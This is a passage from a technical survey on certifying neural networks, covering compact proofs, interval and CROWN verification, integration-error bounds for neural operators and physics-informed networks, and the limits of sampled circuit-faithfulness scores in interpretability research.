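Wu and colleagues adapted their method from the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote for networks that find the largest of several numbers. A compact proof consists of a program that computes a guaranteed accuracy from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. If the explanation of how the network works leaves out some part of it, the program has to assume that part does the most harm it could on any input.

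Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such strategies and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. They checked the approach on another 604 networks with varying numbers of inputs. All the networks have a single attention layer and no MLP. They give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to.

Enumeration is the longest of the 102 proofs. The next proof guarantees the 95.3 per cent mentioned earlier. It uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which is most extreme when it mixes the fewest different numbers. If the network is right on all the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on those with more.

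The other 100 strategies avoid going through all combinations of three numbers, but their guarantees are looser. The best type guarantees 70.2 per cent on average, with about 2²¹ operations instead of 2²⁵. If the program also avoids multiplying out the matrices that determine attention, the guarantee falls to 31.6 per cent.

A proof can recover some of the lost tightness by keeping together terms that cancel. Suppose one part of a network adds a quantity between 0 and 10 to a score and another part subtracts the same quantity. The total effect is zero, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for a change of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent.

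Proofs of the same type also gave tighter guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The explanation treats the table of attention scores as one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, plus a small remainder. The guarantee tended to be tighter when the pattern was larger relative to the remainder. For one type of proof, this accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

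### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues found the remainder, everything in the attention scores except the main pattern, hardest to bound. The main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next largest component, so ignoring the remainder should introduce very little error. But the scores come from multiplying four matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the four small errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

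In slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Gross and colleagues give an example of how quickly this happens. They want the largest difference between two entries in the same row of a matrix product. This matters because a network's prediction depends only on differences between scores.

| How they bound the difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the matrices and compute it exactly | 1.8 |
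| Take twice the largest entry of the product | 2.0 |
| Multiply only some of the matrices and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound every matrix separately | 97 |

The last bound takes the least computation but is about 54 times too large, because it ignores the minus signs that make terms cancel. For example, multiplying the row (1, −1) by a matrix whose two rows are both (3, 0) gives (0, 0), so the true difference between the entries is 0. The bound is instead calculated from each row of the matrix separately. The entries in each row differ by 3, and each row gets a weight of size 1, so the bound is 3 + 3 = 6.

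In a larger matrix with random signs, a sum of n terms of similar size typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Each multiplication can therefore loosen the bound by a factor of about √n. The inner matrices in these networks have 32 rows, so the factor is nearly 6, and these factors multiply across a chain of several matrices.

We saw the same loss when adding up the patternless weights of the addition network, and before that in the rectangle bound. The phases let us avoid this loss because we could tell from the curve's waves which errors would cancel, but structureless noise has no similar pattern to use. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, proving that they stay small would require most of the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid.

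Their slides suggest three remedies. The first is to fine-tune the network, or train it a little further, so that it matches its explanation more closely and leaves less noise to bound. The second is to use heuristic arguments, which estimate the combined error by assuming that its parts are unrelated unless there is a known connection. The third is sampling. Heuristic arguments and sampling would give more realistic figures, but neither gives a guarantee that holds for every input. Fine-tuning keeps the guarantee, but only for the altered network.

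Work since then has not removed the obstacle. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four ways of explaining networks against qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation. They rated compact proofs highly, partly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings.) But they note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds with this method on much larger models.

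Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies as a different bottleneck. It proposes building them from crosscoders, auxiliary networks that describe several layers of a model with one shared set of features. Gross and colleagues had also suggested giving the work to AI systems such as Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof. Automation could save a lot of labour and might find cancellations that people miss, but it would not help where the noise has no structure.

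There is some evidence that training can tighten a bound in a real language model. Ladner and Althoff retrained an interpretable stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, using a method designed to make verification easier, and left GPT-2 itself unchanged. The certified bound on the difference between the stand-in and the model fell by about 90 per cent. They had to certify each layer separately because their verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

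## Interval arithmetic, and verifiers that include integration error

The bounds so far all start from an explanation of the layer. Neural network verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output, do not need one. They take the weights and a set of inputs and use bound propagation, which means passing guaranteed ranges or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. Some recent verifiers also handle integrals, using error bounds much like those in the earlier sections.

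### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with a range that must contain it. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) gives the rules. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c]. To multiply a range by a negative weight, we multiply both ends and swap them. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to just the two ends. If we follow these rules through every layer, the final range contains the network's output for every input in the starting ranges.

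The final range is usually too wide, because the rules treat quantities as unrelated even when they depend on the same input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives a range from −2 to 2. The same happens with neurons. We saw that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which never exceeds 1 for these x. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives their sum a range from 0 to 2, even though no value of x makes both neurons output 1 at once.

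The same loss is larger in the addition network. In one frequency group with evenly spread phases and widths that add up to 2π, each neuron's ReLU(cos(s + φ)) can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 if the angle s can be anywhere on the circle. To find the largest output, interval arithmetic sets every neuron with a positive output weight to 1 and all the others to 0. The positive part of cos(t + 2φ) has an area of 2 over a full turn, so the computed output range is [−2, 2]. This range is vacuous because it is three times as wide as the true one: the true output is (2/3) · cos(2s − t), which stays within ±2/3.

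Cutting the circle into pieces and treating each one separately gives narrower ranges. On a piece of width Δ, no neuron's output changes by more than Δ, so the half-width of its range is at most Δ/2. The absolute values of the output weights add up to 4, the area under |cos(t + 2φ)|. The range of the layer's output therefore has a half-width of at most 2Δ, so a precision of 0.05 takes about 250 pieces.

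A program that computes each neuron's actual range needs fewer pieces, because half the neurons are off at any angle and those near their peak hardly change. The half-width is then at most about 0.67Δ, so roughly 85 pieces are enough. Each piece requires computing both ends of a range, which brings the total to about 170 evaluations of the layer. The task contains at most 118 distinct angles, since s is always a multiple of π/59. Evaluating the layer at all of them takes less computation and gives exact results.

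### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that encloses each neuron between two lines instead of two numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses the lines

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign, ReLU(z) is exactly 0 or exactly z, and there is nothing to approximate.

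To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN works backwards through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Collect the terms, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons plus a constant.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then find the largest value of this linear function over the allowed inputs.

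This works through any number of layers because a weighted sum of linear bounds is also a linear bound, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Terms that depend on the same input can now cancel in step 3. In the example of |x|, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add to 1, the largest value of |x|, whereas interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2.

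CROWN needs the ranges l and u before it starts. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes two ways to get them: interval arithmetic, which is simpler, and running CROWN on each inner layer in turn. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, a single backward pass of CROWN takes about as long as computing a gradient.

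For the running layer over the whole circle, every z lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. If we set α to ½, the lower line is z/2. Both lines then contain z/2, the linear half of the ReLU, whose contributions cancel across the group. This leaves an extra ½ for each neuron with a positive output weight, and these add up to ½ · 2 = 1. The output range is therefore [−1, 1], which is half as wide as before but still wider than the true ±2/3. Other values of α cannot narrow the computed range, because at the centre of the circle every upper line has height ½ and every lower line has height 0.

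Linear bounds improve faster than intervals as we cut the circle into smaller pieces. On a piece of width Δ, only neurons whose input crosses zero within that piece need approximating. They are a fraction Δ/π of the group, and their linear bounds are off by at most Δ/2, so the excess over the true range is at most about Δ²/2. About 20 pieces give a precision of 0.05.

### Splitting at the kinks

Verifiers can also split a problem by neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to an undecided neuron as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear. *Beta-CROWN* builds these sign conditions into the backward pass. With 116 undecided neurons there could be 2¹¹⁶ combinations, so verifiers normally split only the neurons that matter most.

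Hardly any of those combinations can occur on a circle. Each neuron switches on once and off once as s goes around, so 116 neurons divide the circle into at most 232 arcs. Within an arc, the same neurons are always active, and the layer's output is exactly A cos s + B sin s for some numbers A and B. Moving to the next arc adds or removes one neuron, so a program can update A and B instead of recomputing them. Since A and B depend on the candidate answer through cos t and sin t, the program would keep four running totals.

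After sorting, this calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons, as the quadrature bound does. For neurons that follow single waves, it gives the layer's exact output at every angle, and so a bound very close to the true integration error, while the quadrature bounds are far larger. The calculation takes each trained output phase as it is, so it doesn't rely on the output phase being twice the input phase.

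### Comparison with the quadrature bound

The table compares these methods on one frequency group. The last row gives the bound Yip and colleagues proved for frequency 12, using the trained phases and the whole ReLU. The other figures assume evenly spread phases.

| Method | Prior knowledge of the layer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, whole circle | None | One pass | Output within ±2 |
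| Linear bounds, whole circle | None | About one gradient pass | Output within ±1 |
| Intervals on pieces | Inputs lie on a circle | About 85 pieces | Output range to within 0.05 |
| Linear bounds on pieces | Inputs lie on a circle | About 20 pieces | Output range to within 0.05 |
| Trying every angle | Inputs lie on a circle | 118 angles | Exact for the task |
| Splitting at the kinks | Each neuron is a single wave | At most 232 updates | Exact at every angle |
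| Quadrature bound | Single waves and doubled phases | One pass over the sorted neurons | Within 0.55 of the ideal score |

The quadrature bound is tighter than that of a verifier that uses no knowledge of the layer's structure, but looser than that of one that uses the circle. The layer's raw input is a vector of 128 numbers, and cutting a 128-dimensional box into pieces is infeasible, so the verifier needs the circle, which takes some interpretation to find. Once a researcher has found it, general methods give tighter bounds here than quadrature does, with a manageable amount of computation.

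Verifiers apply far more widely than the quadrature bound, which needs neurons that form a fine enough sampling of one known curve. The tutorial lists ReLU, tanh, multiplication, division and trigonometric functions among the operations its software handles. Verifiers can also test an explanation if someone supplies the difference between the network and the explanation as a single larger network, as verified circuit discovery does.

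The quadrature bound mainly adds an explanation of why the layer computes the formula, which is that the neurons sample a curve whose integral is a cosine. Interval arithmetic and CROWN certify a range, and they would process a layer with random weights in the same way. Splitting at the kinks would too, and would give a large error if the output phases were random. A small error from that method would prove that the layer computes the formula, without showing why.

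### Intervals as a quadrature rule

Intervals can also bound an integral directly. If a function stays between 2 and 3 on a strip of width 0.5, the area under it there is between 1 and 1.5. Gründler and colleagues used this principle to build AdaQuad, a method for certifying averages such as the root-mean-square size of a network's output, slopes or curvature. AdaQuad integrates over the network's inputs, whereas the addition network's integral runs over neurons.

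These averages matter for networks that solve differential equations. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a position (and often a time) as input and returns the solution's value there. Training checks the equation only at sampled points. Gründler and colleagues warn that samples alone cannot give a guarantee because a network can have a narrow spike between them.

AdaQuad repeats four steps:

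1. Use interval arithmetic to find a range for the integrand on each box of inputs.
2. Take the width of the range times the volume of the box as that box's error bound, and add these up.
3. Mark the boxes with the largest error bounds until they account for a chosen share θ of the total.
4. Split the marked boxes into smaller ones and start again.

We can try this on the earlier example of x² between 0 and 1, with four equal strips. From left to right, the error bounds are 0.016, 0.047, 0.078 and 0.109, for a total of 0.25. This is twice the a priori bound of 0.125, but it doesn't require working out the steepest slope by hand. With θ = ½, AdaQuad marks the two strips on the right, which account for three quarters of the total. Cutting each of these strips in half reduces their combined error bound by half, so the total falls to 0.156.

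The convergence theorem generalises this. Suppose that splitting a box always reduces its error bound to at most a fraction ρ of what it was. Each round then multiplies the total by at most

1 − θ(1 − ρ).

With θ and ρ both ½, the factor is 0.75, so the bound falls by at least a quarter each round. Gründler and colleagues prove that the condition on ρ holds if the width of the computed range is at most a known constant times some power of the box's size, and the method uses that constant to decide how finely to split. They construct suitable ranges for a network's values, first derivatives and second derivatives.

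This rate is per round, and the number of boxes grows each round. Halving every side of a box produces 2ᵈ boxes in d dimensions, so the approach is practical only with few inputs, and the experiments use one or two.

In one dimension, they trained 100 networks with three layers of 32 neurons and 100 with one layer of 200 neurons to fit a bell-shaped curve. The gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank at a steady geometric rate for both kinds of network. For averages involving derivatives, the gap started about ten times larger in the deeper networks. In two dimensions, the networks fitted a disc with a soft edge. AdaQuad concentrated its boxes around the edge and left the flat regions coarse, especially for the deep network. AdaQuad also certified the average residual of a PINN on a square.

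If each neuron in a ReLU network is either on at every corner of a box or off at every corner, the network is linear throughout the box, so a simple quadrature rule integrates it without error. The arcs of the circle were easy to handle for the same reason.

For the averages with derivatives and for the PINN, Gründler and colleagues halved the boxes, because the constants that the theorem requires were often far too pessimistic. The bounds are still valid, since each box's range is correct however the boxes are chosen. Halving doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition in general, so the speed of convergence isn't guaranteed, but halving reduced the errors steadily in the runs they plotted.

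### Layers with an integral built in

Some networks contain integrals by design. A neural operator takes a whole function as its input and returns another function, such as the electric potential produced by a given distribution of charge. In a common type, the Fourier neural operator, each layer computes

σ(W z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − y) · z(y) dy).

Here z is the function from the previous layer, κ is a function learned in training, W and b are ordinary weights, and σ is the activation function. The integral is over positions in space.

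In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over grid points, and an ordinary verifier certifies only that sum. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) give an example of the error this can miss in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*. They disturb an input function by 0.2 · sin²(8πx), which is zero at all eight points of an evenly spaced grid. A verifier working on that grid detects no change in the input, but the true output shifts by 0.1 everywhere. The same problem occurred earlier, when the quadrature estimate gave an area of 0 for a similar wave.

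Their method certifies the integral itself, by adding the quadrature error to the range. The rule depends on the integrand. For smooth neuron functions such as tanh and an exactly known input, they divide the domain into cells and place n nodes in each by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which integrates polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly. The error in a cell is then at most

(16/3) · r · M/16ⁿ,

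where r is half the width of the cell, and M is the integrand's largest size within a distance 4r of the cell's centre in the complex plane. Each extra node divides the bound by 16.

When the integrand has a kink, or when the input can vary within a band, they use two nodes per cell and a slope bound:

error in a cell ≤ 0.128 · (width of the cell)² · (steepest slope in the cell).

The derivation is the same as for the addition network's rectangles. The number 0.128 is the average distance from a point in the cell to its nearest node, in units of the cell's width. Two evenly placed nodes would give 0.125, so the Gauss–Legendre positions have no advantage when we know only the slope.

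Hsiang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to carry a range for the function's value and a range for its slope through every layer, using the chain rule for the slope. They then use the quadrature formula to convert the slope range into an error bound, and widen the layer's range by that amount at both ends. They do the same for CROWN, whose linear bounds become integrals over the input function.

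For smooth networks, the choice of integration rule can greatly affect the width of the computed range. On a two-layer tanh network with a fixed input, a simple rule based on slopes gave a range 0.033 wide in 49 seconds, while the Gauss–Legendre rule gave one about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ wide in 53 seconds. The second width holds only in exact arithmetic, because the calculation leaves out the computer's rounding error. When the input could vary, both rules had to rely on slopes, and the Gauss–Legendre range was at most 1.7 per cent tighter.

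### Keeping correlations

Hsiang and colleagues tested how far the output could move if the input function changed by up to 0.001 at every point. They compared the certified width with the largest output difference they found by trying 4,096 disturbances. The search gives only a lower limit on the true width, so the ratio of the certified width to that difference may overstate how loose the bound is, but can't understate it.

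For the Poisson equation in one dimension, which describes electric potential among other things, the ratio was 56 with interval arithmetic and 4.9 with CROWN. Interval arithmetic took 0.55 seconds, while CROWN took half an hour because it needs a separate backward pass for every cell of the output. This made CROWN impractical in two dimensions.

They therefore improved the interval method for two-dimensional problems in two ways. First, they let the bounds vary across a cell instead of keeping them constant. Second, they wrote the effect of a disturbance as a linear response of the whole network plus a remainder. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the linear response, and only the remainder goes through interval arithmetic. The table shows the ratio of certified width to the width found by search. The Burgers equation is a simple model of a viscous fluid, with time as the second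 dimension.

| Improvement | Poisson, two dimensions | Burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,069 | 987 |
| Bounds that vary across a cell | 651 | 846 |
| Linear response plus remainder | 1,416 | 739 |
| Both | 7.5 | 4.9 |

Each improvement alone leaves the bound nearly useless, but together they tighten it more than 200-fold. Gross and colleagues also tightened their compact proofs by keeping terms that cancel together, though the gain was much smaller.

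The largest test used a pretrained weather model with 572.5 million parameters and eight layers. Hsiang and colleagues bounded the highest temperature it predicts, six hours ahead, anywhere in a rectangle around California for the afternoon of 15 July 2023. The certified maximum was 47.240°C, and the highest value at the model's own grid points was 47.194°C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one GPU.

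This result is impressive for a model of that size, but the certificate covers only one input, a recorded state of the atmosphere with a smooth formula filling the spaces between measurements. It allows no uncertainty in that state. Hsiang and colleagues did not try to certify a range of inputs, because the bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers. The certificate also applies only to the model's forecast, so the actual temperature could have been higher.

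### From a residual to an error

Users of a network that solves an equation mostly want to know how far its answer is from the true solution. They can't measure this directly because the true solution is unknown, but they can compute the residual, the amount by which the network's answer fails to satisfy the equation. *Function-Space Certification* bounds the residual over the whole domain, as ∂-CROWN, an earlier extension of CROWN, does for PINNs.

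A stability constant turns a residual into an error bound by limiting how much a given violation of the equation can change its solution. The one-dimensional Poisson equation on an interval of length 1 is −u″ = a, where a is given and u is fixed at both ends. Suppose a network's answer v has a residual r = −v″ − a. Subtracting the two equations gives −e″ = r for the error e = v − u, so the error solves the same equation with r in place of a.

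If r is never larger than ε, the error can bend no more sharply than the curve ε · x(1 − x)/2, whose second derivative is −ε everywhere. This curve is zero at both ends and reaches ε/8 in the middle. Allowing for an error of up to δ at the ends, we get

|v − u| ≤ ε/8 + δ.

For one trained network, the certified values were ε = 0.1105 and δ = 0.0024, so the solution error is at most 0.0162. The measured error was 0.0031. The bounds were much looser for other equations.

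| Equation | Certified residual | Certified solution error | Measured solution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.94 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |
| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.0007 |

(The Burgers figures are root-mean-square values, and the others are maximums.)

For the Helmholtz equation, which describes vibrations at a fixed frequency, the residual bound is tight and gives the true maximum to within 0.0006. But the certified bound on the solution error is 18.03, about 26,000 times the measured error. The exact solution never exceeds about 0.003 here, so this bound is vacuous.

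The cause is resonance in the stress test that Hsiang and colleagues chose, −u″ − κ²u = a on a circle of length 1, with κ² 0.02 below (8π)². A wave with four cycles satisfies −u″ = (8π)²u, so the left side of the equation multiplies it by 0.02, and a residual in the shape of that wave produces an error 50 times as large. The stability constant must cover the worst residual of a given size, so it is about 64 when the residual and error are measured by their maximum values. The network's actual residual must contain almost none of the resonant wave, or the measured error would be far larger.

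A sharper calculation could use the shape of the residual as well as its size. Only the four-cycle wave grows, and all the others shrink by a factor of at least 276. If the residual consisted entirely of those other waves, its root-mean-square size of 0.118 would cause an error of at most 0.0004, compared with a measured 0.0003. One would still have to certify how much of the four-cycle wave the residual contains and multiply that amount by 50. The amount is an integral, so the Gauss–Legendre rule could bound it very tightly. The wave bound for the addition network uses the same method.

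Errors that grow over time are harder to control. For the Burgers network, the stability estimate allows the initial error to grow about 105-fold by the final time. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaos, the estimate includes a factor of at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, after only 0.8 units of time. Hsiang and colleagues certified only the residual for this equation. That was still useful, because the bounds stayed tight when the residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 around the tenth step, which showed that the jump came from the network's predictions breaking down and not from the verifier.

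### Other bounds for equation-solving networks

Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, prove that a shrinking residual leads to the right solution if the network's successive approximations stay within a compact set of functions, which roughly means that they cannot become ever more jagged. They also convert the network's errors in satisfying the equation, boundary conditions and initial conditions into explicit bounds on the solution error.

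An upper bound alone can't distinguish a bad solution from a loose proof, so some researchers also prove lower bounds. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, do this for ordinary differential equations, which describe change over time only. Take the equation x′ = x, whose solutions grow exponentially. If a network starts with an error of 0.01 and its residual never exceeds 0.002, its error at time 1 is at least

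0.01 · e − 0.002 · (e − 1) ≈ 0.024.

Changing the minus sign to a plus gives an upper bound of about 0.031. But many PINNs match the starting value exactly by construction, so the first term is zero and the lower bound is negative and therefore trivial. For linear equations, Huseynov and colleagues recover some information by using the sign of the residual as well as its size.

Another approach is to use networks with a simpler structure. In *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) use networks that are piecewise linear on a mesh. The finite element method, a standard numerical method, also produces a solution on such a mesh. For linear problems, they can compute the network's exact signed error relative to that solution at every point. They then estimate the difference between the finite element solution and the true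 one.

Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, start from a general relation for well-behaved equations:

c · ‖r‖ ≤ error ≤ C · ‖r‖.

The constants c and C depend only on the equation and its domain. The size ‖r‖ is a dual norm, which measures the largest effect the residual can have on any suitable test function. It is hard to compute on a complicated shape, such as a machine part, so the method computes versions of it on two simpler shapes. One contains the domain and gives the upper bound, and the other lies inside the domain and gives the lower bound. The method treats the network as a black box by design and needs only its values at chosen points, so it can certify two networks with different internal workings in the same way.

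## What sampled faithfulness scores can and cannot show

Most evidence about circuits in language models comes from sampled faithfulness scores, because few of the proofs and verifiers described so far work on models that large. Such a score can reliably estimate an average, but it depends heavily on how researchers switch off the parts of the model outside the circuit.

### Switching off the rest of the model

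The components in a circuit still need inputs from the components outside it, so researchers can't just delete everything else. They replace the outside activity with something uninformative, which they call ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activity to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a set of prompts.
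- Resample ablation uses the activity that the component had on a different prompt.

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, while the other two keep whatever is the same across all the prompts.

The most studied example is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". In 2023, researchers identified a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 Small, an early 117-million-parameter language model. They scored the circuit by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With mean ablation, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

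Other common scores compare different things. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities for the next word are. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, subtract a baseline from the logit difference:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model).

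Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 1 when everything is ablated. The circuit recovers 75 per cent of the full model's logit difference, or 67 per cent if we first subtract the ablated baseline from both.

### How much the choices matter

Miller and colleagues rescored the GPT-2 circuit with small changes to the procedure. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The median score was well over 100 per cent when they ablated connections only at the word positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to the original claim. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Even computing the mean over more prompts raised the score.

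The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 4/4.5, or 89 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 per cent, because the second prompt's small denominator gives it a score of 200 per cent. In the GPT-2 test, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well.

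Some of this disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the position of each word. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods based on resampling had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly when the researchers scored them against the correct circuit for resampling.

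Newer benchmarks fix the replacement so that methods can be compared on equal terms. Mueller and colleagues use activity from a matched prompt with a different answer, and test models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their scores, CMD, is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuits of all sizes, so 0 is best. On the sentence task in GPT-2, a fast gradient-based search scored 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement as the benchmark and 0.29 when it used mean activity. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since a search does better when it resembles the test.

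CMD is itself a quadrature. It applies the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, to measurements at ten circuit sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections. The sizes are closely spaced at the small end, so small circuits get little weight. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 5 per cent and matched the model perfectly at every larger size, its CMD would be about 0.07, close to the best results on several of the benchmark's tasks. The method would get this score despite failing on the small circuits, which people could understand most easily.

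The benchmark's other score, CPR, is the average faithfulness, and higher is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a top CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the sentence task, from a team that combined several search methods. A score this high means the circuits favored the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. CPR is therefore useful for finding components that help with a task, but a high score is not evidence that a circuit matches the model.

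### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a faithfulness score can identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the expected answer on 100 new prompts. On most tasks, the expected answer was the full model's own answer. For four tasks on pretrained language models, they compared pairs of circuits found by the same search method. The circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and 37.6 to 44.1 per cent with zero ablation, depending on the search method.

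Their explanation is that ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit works, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, and restored the full model's activity on some connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

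These results are good evidence that the replacement affects the ranking, but the rates for resampling probably overstate the practical problem. The circuits in the misranked pairs differed by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, which is a handful of answers. The test on new prompts also used resampling, so it shows how a circuit behaves under ablation rather than whether it is the mechanism the intact model uses. The search for connections to restore had up to 50 attempts per pair to reverse a ranking, though each reversal also had to hold on the new prompts. The losses from zero ablation are harder to dismiss, because for one search method the preferred circuit in misranked pairs was 11.8 points worse on average.

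### What a sample supports

A sample supports a statement about an average over a stated distribution of inputs, with a stated level of confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this precise. If every measurement lies between 0 and 1, the average of n independent measurements differs from the true average by t or more with probability at most

2 · e^(−2nt²).

For example, suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the model on 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which puts the true rate of agreement between 90.7 and 99.3 per cent. With 100 prompts the margin would be 13.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 18,400 prompts.

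The size of the network does not appear in the formula, so 18,400 prompts are enough for a model of any size. But the prompts must come from the distribution that the claim is about, and the researcher must choose the circuit before drawing them. Hoeffding's inequality also requires measurements with known bounds. Agreement on a single prompt qualifies because it is always 0 or 1, but the percentage of logit difference recovered does not, because it has no upper limit.

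The circuit is also an estimate from a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that it varied widely between prompts for the same task. Repeating the circuit search on 100 resampled versions of the data often produced substantially different circuits. Rewording the prompts or changing the search settings also changed the circuits. The paper recommends that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable a circuit is.

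Resampling can also guarantee stability. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search many times, each time deleting most of the examples at random, and keeps only the components that the search selects consistently. Suppose each run deletes any given example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in more than 95 per cent of runs. Replacing five of the examples would not affect a run that deleted all five, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Even if the other 41 per cent of runs all left the component out, it would still appear in more than 54 per cent and so keep its majority.

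This argument works with any search method, and Anani and colleagues applied it to image models and GPT-2. The guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, because a finite number of runs can only estimate the 95 per cent figure. It covers changes to the examples used in the search but does not bound how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's.

### What a sample can miss

To see why sampling cannot bound the worst case, suppose the error of a circuit is zero for every input between 0 and 1, except for a narrow spike where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce such a spike:

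(1/w) · [ReLU(x − a + w) − 2 · ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w)].

This function peaks at x = a and is zero outside a range of width 2w. If that range is a millionth wide, 1,000 random inputs have only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. The sample will almost certainly give an average error of 0, close to the true average of 0.0000005, but it will also give a largest error of 0, when the true value is 1. Taking more samples makes a spike of this width easier to find, but a narrower one can always fit between the sampled points.

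A limit on the error's slope rules out a large spike between samples. If the error can change by at most 2 per unit of input and we measure it at points 0.001 apart, then between two points it can rise at most 0.001 above the larger measurement. The samples alone cannot provide that limit, so we have to derive it from the weights, as Yip and colleagues did for the addition network. Even with the limit, covering the input space with points is practical only in a few dimensions, as is dividing it into boxes.

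Automatic integration routines in scientific software have the same weakness as the earlier error estimate, which compared four strips with eight. A typical routine compares two rules, for example with 7 and 15 nodes, and divides the interval only where they disagree. If both rules miss the spike, the routine stops and returns 0.

### Circuits verified over a continuous region

Hadad and colleagues replace the sampled test with a proof. They require that

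‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a continuous region,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. In their experiments, the region consists of all images within a small distance of three chosen images.

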